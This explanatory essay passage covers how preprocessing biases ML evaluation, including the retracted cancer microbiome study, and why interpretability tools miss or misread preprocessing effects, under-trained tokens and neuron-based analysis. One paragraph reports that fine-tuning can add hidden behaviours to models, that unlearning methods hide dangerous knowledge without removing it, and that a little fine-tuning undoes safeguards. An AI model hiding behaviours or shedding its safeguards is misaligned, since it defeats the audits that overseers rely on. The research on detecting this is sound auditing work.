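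*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing can bias the result of an evaluation even when it uses only the inputs. Most statisticians know not to choose features using the correct answers for the test records, but steps that use only the inputs seem harmless, and a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, explicitly permits some of them.

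In one of their examples, a model predicts a number from a category, such as a patient's rare diagnosis. Engineers often merge categories with too few records into a single "rare" category. Suppose there are 20 equally common categories, a category needs at least two records to stay separate, and the model predicts 0 for anything rare. The true values for the categories average 0 with a variance of 1, and there is no other noise. The data set has 20 training records and one test record.

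The test record counts toward its own category's total, so one matching training record is enough to keep that category separate. A new patient's record doesn't count, so the data set must already contain two matching records. The probabilities of landing in the rare category, which here equal the expected squared errors, are:

Test record: 0.95²⁰ = 0.36

New patient: 0.95²¹ + 21 × 0.05 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.72

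The test error is therefore half the true error. Test error can also be too high, as it was when Moscovich and Rosset selected the most variable features using all the data. In some cases, it was high enough that a researcher would have rejected a model that was better than no model.

Such biases usually shrink as the data set grows, but not for every preprocessing step. Moscovich and Rosset construct a step that leaves every record in the data set unchanged and changes any other record to a fixed value. The test error is then 0 and the true error is 1, however many records there are. Nobody would use such a step deliberately, but milder versions are common. Of 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation to assess predictions, seven had fitted some preprocessing to the whole data set.

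The remedy is to fit every preprocessing step on the training records alone, apply it unchanged to the test records, and repeat this for each split. Common software can do this automatically, but not for data that somebody else has already processed.

This went badly wrong in a well-known cancer study. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that 32 of 33 types of cancer had distinctive traces of microbes, and most of their models identified cancers with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues examined the counts from before normalization. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of the virus *Hepandensovirus*. After normalization, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had the same low value for this virus, and only 77 other samples had a value as low.

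Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, and trained classifiers on the corresponding normalized values. All-zero counts cannot distinguish cancer types, but the median classifier still detected 94 percent of the cases of its cancer type. Testing on held-out samples could not expose the problem, because those samples had the same artificial values. Gihawi and colleagues suspect that the normalization had used information about cancer type, though they could not determine exactly what went wrong.

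The original counts were also wrong, often a thousand times too high, because an earlier step had mistaken human DNA for bacterial DNA. Finding that error required going back to the DNA sequences. The original researchers defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing confirmation in an independent group of patients. According to *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science*, *Nature* nevertheless retracted the 2020 article, after more than a dozen other studies had used its data.

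### When tests do expose the fault

One defense of ordinary evaluation is that a system eventually has to work on real inputs, where its mistakes have consequences. This is a good defense when people can recognize a mistake without relying on the processed data. Anyone who reads Hindi can spot a wrong vowel in a Whisper transcript, whatever the word error rate. The clinic could discover which patients it mistreated if it recorded who recovered and compared the results with their original temperatures. Real use reveals much less when no one records the outcome, as with the undiscovered mistreatment in the Latin American child-welfare system.

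Testing on raw inputs can expose a fault before anyone uses the system. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) recommends training on raw measurements where possible, and testing any model trained on synthetic measurements with real raw ones. But this requires someone to have kept the raw data, and data that look raw may already have been processed. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) studies errors that arise when an algorithm has already filled in some of the measurements.

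Engineers can sometimes detect lost information without training a model. Wei and Wu's audit needed only the normalization code and some sample inputs, which they altered, normalized and compared with the originals. If raw records with known correct answers exist, engineers can also group the records that preprocessing makes identical and check whether their answers differ, which gives a direct estimate of the errors no model could avoid.

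Swapping the preprocessing is useful when nobody knows which step to suspect. In *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019) changed how images were prepared for a trained network by reordering the color channels, skipping the cropping or using another resizing method. Each change altered the network's predictions, but the software ran without warning. They call the resulting mistakes "silent errors".

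A swap of this kind detects a mismatch between training and use. It can't show that the original choice was bad, because a network trained on one color order will do worse with another. To compare the choices, researchers have to retrain the model with each one, as *TokSuite* did for tokenizers and Castro did for Atari defaults. Multiverse analysis does this for whole sets of choices. Even then, the comparison can show that discarded information matters only if one of the alternatives keeps it. Training one network on small gray images and another on large gray images will not show that both networks need color.

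## Can interpretability detect the problem?

Interpretability researchers study how a trained model works inside, so they might find faults that tests of its answers miss. Some use probes to read information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes for a given input. Acharya and colleagues, for example, trained probes to find a word's last letter. Others draw attribution maps, which score each part of the input, such as each pixel, by how much it contributed to the answer. Researchers can also use a feature dictionary to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and then try to label those features.

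### Why these tools can't separate collapsed inputs

Let a(r) stand for all the activations that the learned part g computes when it receives r. If preprocessing turns two raw inputs x and y into the same thing, then

R(x) = R(y), so a(R(x)) = a(R(y))

If preprocessing makes two inputs identical, a probe receives the same numbers for both and gives the same output. A feature dictionary produces the same features, and an attribution map of the model's input is also the same.

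Because the clinic records every temperature above 40 degrees as 40, a probe trained to find out whether the model represents temperatures above 41 would fail. It would also fail if the model received the true temperature and ignored it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can train one classifier on the raw records and another on the processed ones. If only the first succeeds, preprocessing removed the information. This test requires the raw records but not the model, much like Wei and Wu's normalization-only control.

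The argument covers only collapsed inputs, so lossless preprocessing may still leave traces that a tool can find. It also assumes that the researcher looks only at what happens after R. Someone who reads the clinic's code will find the rule min(temperature, 40). Its slope is zero above 40, so an attribution map traced back to the raw temperature would show that the difference between 40.5 and 41.5 has no influence. A doctor would find that suspicious. A map that starts from the recorded value could give the 40 a high score and show no sign of a problem.

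Interpretability tools can also provide indirect hints. If the hospital's model uses age to guess which symptom produced a total, a map could show that the model relies heavily on age, but not whether age matters in itself or substitutes for missing information.

### Does a policy keep a trace of a clipped reward?

An agent usually doesn't receive rewards as input when it acts, but they affect its parameters during training. Suppose two versions of a game look the same and have the same rules, but eating a ghost scores 200 points in one and 20 in the other. Clipping turns both rewards into 1. If everything else about training is identical, including the random numbers, the two networks will have the same parameters, so nobody could tell from a network which version it was trained on. This argument doesn't apply if the part of the screen that the agent receives shows the score.

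This settles the question only when the lost information left no other trace. A language model, for example, is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before its reinforcement learning begins, so it might represent a quality that its reward omits. It is still unknown whether trained policies keep usable traces of rewards that developers clipped or never gave.

Researchers can find traces of training that did take place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron, a unit that computes a single number, in fine-tuned open-weight models with the same neuron in the original versions. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that fine-tuning had added. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it. This fits O'Brien and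 colleagues' finding that a little fine-tuning undoes safeguards added after training.

Comparing neurons in this way requires a version of the model without the change. For a clipped reward, that means training a second agent on the unclipped points. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this and could tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

### Attribution maps that change when the answers don't

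Lossless preprocessing creates a different problem, because a tool may react to a change that makes no difference to the model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, with pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0. It had the same weights w, but they adjusted the constants b in its first layer to cancel the shift m:

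w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Both networks gave the same answer for every image and had an accuracy of 98.3 percent. A reliable attribution method should therefore produce the same map for both.

Several common methods produced different maps for the two networks. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the output. Suppose a black pixel has a gradient of 3. Black is encoded as 0 in the first network and −1 in the second, so the pixel's score is 3 × 0 = 0 in the first and 3 × (−1) = −3 in the second. The second map therefore shows a piece of background as evidence against the answer. Maps of the gradient alone were the same for both networks.

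Another method, integrated gradients, measures each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline image. Adding a constant to every pixel changed the map when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted by the same amount. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the maps changed with either baseline. They also designed a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the map for a digit, although the network's answer stayed the same. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which bases its reference point on how the data vary, was unaffected by all of these shifts.

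No information was lost here, yet the maps still changed, which is almost the opposite of blindness. An engineer who compared maps from two preprocessing pipelines could wrongly conclude that the models relied on different things. In practice, engineers would usually train a separate network for each pipeline, so the weights would also differ, making the maps even harder to compare. Normalizing the images to cancel the shift before drawing the maps would solve the problem for many of the methods, but only for that shift.

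### Explanations that doctors can't read back

Even a correct explanation may refer to quantities that its readers don't understand. *Explainability Challenges in Medical AI* (Salih, 2026) argues that this often happens in medicine. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original measurements with weighted combinations of them, so the explanation refers to those combinations instead.

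Suppose a patient's blood pressure is b above average and their cholesterol is c above average. PCA might produce two components, 0.6b + 0.8c and 0.8b − 0.6c. If a model weights the first by 2 and the second by 1, a doctor can't easily tell which measurement matters more. Salih objects that components have no meaningful units and that each measurement's contribution is spread over several of them.

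For a linear model, though, anyone with the PCA weights can translate the explanation back exactly:

2(0.6b + 0.8c) + (0.8b − 0.6c) = 2b + c

The translation is harder for a neural network. Engineers also often discard the later components to reduce the number of inputs, which loses information. If they keep only the first component here, a patient with b = 20 and c = 0 has the same value, 12, as a patient with b = 0 and c = 15. No explanation of the model could then show whether blood pressure or cholesterol was responsible for a patient's result.

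The way researchers prepare training data can also make explanations of a model misleading. Medical researchers often match sick and healthy people by sex or ethnicity so that these don't distort their results. Suppose 60 men and 30 women in a study have a disease, and the researchers add 60 healthy men and 30 healthy women. Half of each sex is now sick, so a model trained on these data can't use sex alone to predict the disease, even if men are twice as likely to get it. An explanation that gives sex no weight could describe the model accurately, but readers could wrongly conclude that sex is unrelated to the disease.

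Salih gives similar examples for other steps. If engineers drop insulin because it closely tracks glucose, no explanation can include insulin. If software fills a gap in a record, an explanation may attribute the patient's risk to a value that nobody measured.

Salih's article is a commentary without new data, so it can't establish how often doctors are misled. It recommends filling gaps in the data in several ways and checking whether the resulting explanations agree. Telling doctors how the data was processed may also help. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, reports that some health professionals trusted a system less when they didn't know who had processed its data or how.

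### Finding tokens that a model never learned

Interpretability has had a clear success with tokenizers. Developers finish the tokenizer before they train the model, so the tokenizer's vocabulary can include tokens that rarely or never occur in the training text. Such tokens can make a model produce nonsense. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to them in 2023, and the best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

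BPE itself creates some of these tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitromeFan" and " TheNitrome", a fragment that BPE built while forming the longer token. Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer rarely uses the fragment.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect such tokens from a model's parameters. A language model has an output embedding for every token, which it uses to calculate the token's probability. At each step, training makes tokens that were not the correct next token less likely. This pushes the embeddings of tokens that never occur in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector u, and then calculate how far each token's embedding E is from that direction:

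distance = 1 − (E·u)/(‖E‖‖u‖)

A small distance suggests that the token hardly ever appeared in the training text. Many models also have separate input embeddings. In these models, a token's input embedding changes only when the token occurs in the text, except that weight decay, a common training setting, gradually shrinks it. An unusually small input embedding is therefore a warning sign that the token was rare in training.

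Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens by prompting the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 percent. In OLMo, an open model, testing the whole vocabulary found only 16 more such tokens than testing the top 2 percent. OLMo's training data are public, and the embedding measures correlated closely with how often each token occurred in the data.

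The method also shows what can happen when developers reuse a tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Model | Under-trained tokens confirmed, out of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX 20B has few under-trained tokens, probably because the model and its tokenizer were trained on the same collection of text. OLMo reused that tokenizer with different training data and has many more. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. These differences support Alqahtani and colleagues' advice to check whether an old vocabulary suits a new model.

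Developers can use the same idea to choose between tokenizers. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two small models whose vocabularies were the same except for the last 10 percent, which held ordinary BPE tokens in one and multi-word tokens in the other. The model with multi-word tokens had far fewer under-trained tokens, judging by how far its embeddings were from those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training.

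Embeddings probably don't reveal most of the tokens that a model handles badly. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 12 and 20 percent of tokens failed at least one of these tests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 17 percent failed, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 0.4 percent of the vocabulary as under-trained in the earlier Llama 3 8B. Most of this difference comes from *GlitchPatch*'s broader definition of a badly handled token, but not just from its counting test, since tokens that failed only that test made up 15 to 29 percent of the failures.

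Tang and colleagues then repaired the input instead of the model. Their software finds other tokens that spell the same text as a faulty token, tests which replacement the model handles best, and uses that one. This fixed 85 percent of the faulty tokens on average and left the normal ones alone. By comparison, correcting activations fixed 25 percent, editing embeddings fixed 58 percent, and adding trained parameters fixed 71 percent.

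Deleting the faulty tokens' merge rules from BPE worked much worse, creating more faulty tokens than it fixed. Removing the rule for "rastructure", for example, also stopped the tokenizer from building the normal token "Infrastructure", which the model then failed to handle.

### Words that a model puts back together

Interpretability can also show how a model processes words that its tokenizer splits up. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify the current and previous tokens from the model's activations. At the last token of a word or name, this information faded quickly in the early layers.

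Feucht and colleagues interpret the fading as a sign that the model has replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole word. They used the fading to list the model's "implicit vocabulary", the words and phrases that the model treats as units but its tokenizer splits. Yang and colleagues found that blocking attention between a word's characters reduced performance, which is stronger evidence that models need to assemble words.

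Researchers may also mistake an effect of the tokenizer for a general fact about language models. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped how the parts of a small transformer responded to different tokens. They found a previously unknown structure that seems to count spaces and line breaks. The overall map looked similar in four models trained from different random starting points, which suggests that the map wasn't an accident of one training run. But the models were trained on the same kind of data with the same tokenizer, which often gives a space its own token. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why spaces mattered so much. Retraining with another tokenizer would show whether the structure depends on it. Gurnee and colleagues' character-counting mechanism might likewise look different in a model that received bytes.

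### Choosing what to read

Researchers who inspect a model also have to choose in advance which units to look at. If their tool gives two different internal states the same description, they can't tell those states apart from the description alone.

Researchers first tried to interpret individual neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and many researchers turned to feature dictionaries.

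A common way to build a dictionary is to train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the activations a by a sum of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength f that is zero or positive:

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalizes errors in the approximation, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers choose λ and the number of directions before training. The description omits anything left over in a − â, even if the model uses it.

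In 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, so explanations based on neurons need not be longer. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and blamed much of the earlier confusion on poor tools and network designs. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

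An interpretability tool can make a neuron's functions seem less related than they are. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", but the tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Cammarata also warns that the 90 percent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function.

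*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialized parts, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

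In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9 percent increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that the model tested by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, instead of 7.8 percent, if the count includes an expert that is always on. These counts suggest that nobody could check a large model's neurons by hand, though they don't show whether each neuron is understandable.

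Researchers also get different answers depending on whether they look at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospel writer John. The neuron's output connects the two topics by making the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

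Other researchers at Anthropic still hold the older view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. The two positions are partly compatible, because a neuron could do one thing at a time but different things in different contexts. A researcher may therefore find it easy to tell what a neuron is doing now, but harder to find a single description that always holds.

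Whichever unit researchers choose, they often have to describe its meaning in words, and the tokenizer can affect this step too. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes lenses, tools that turn activations into something people can read, usually a list of tokens with probabilities. A neuron that promotes "John" is easy to read this way because "John" is a single token. If a neuron promoted "undeclared" in a model with Gemma4-31B's tokenizer, the list might show only "unde", the first of the word's three pieces.
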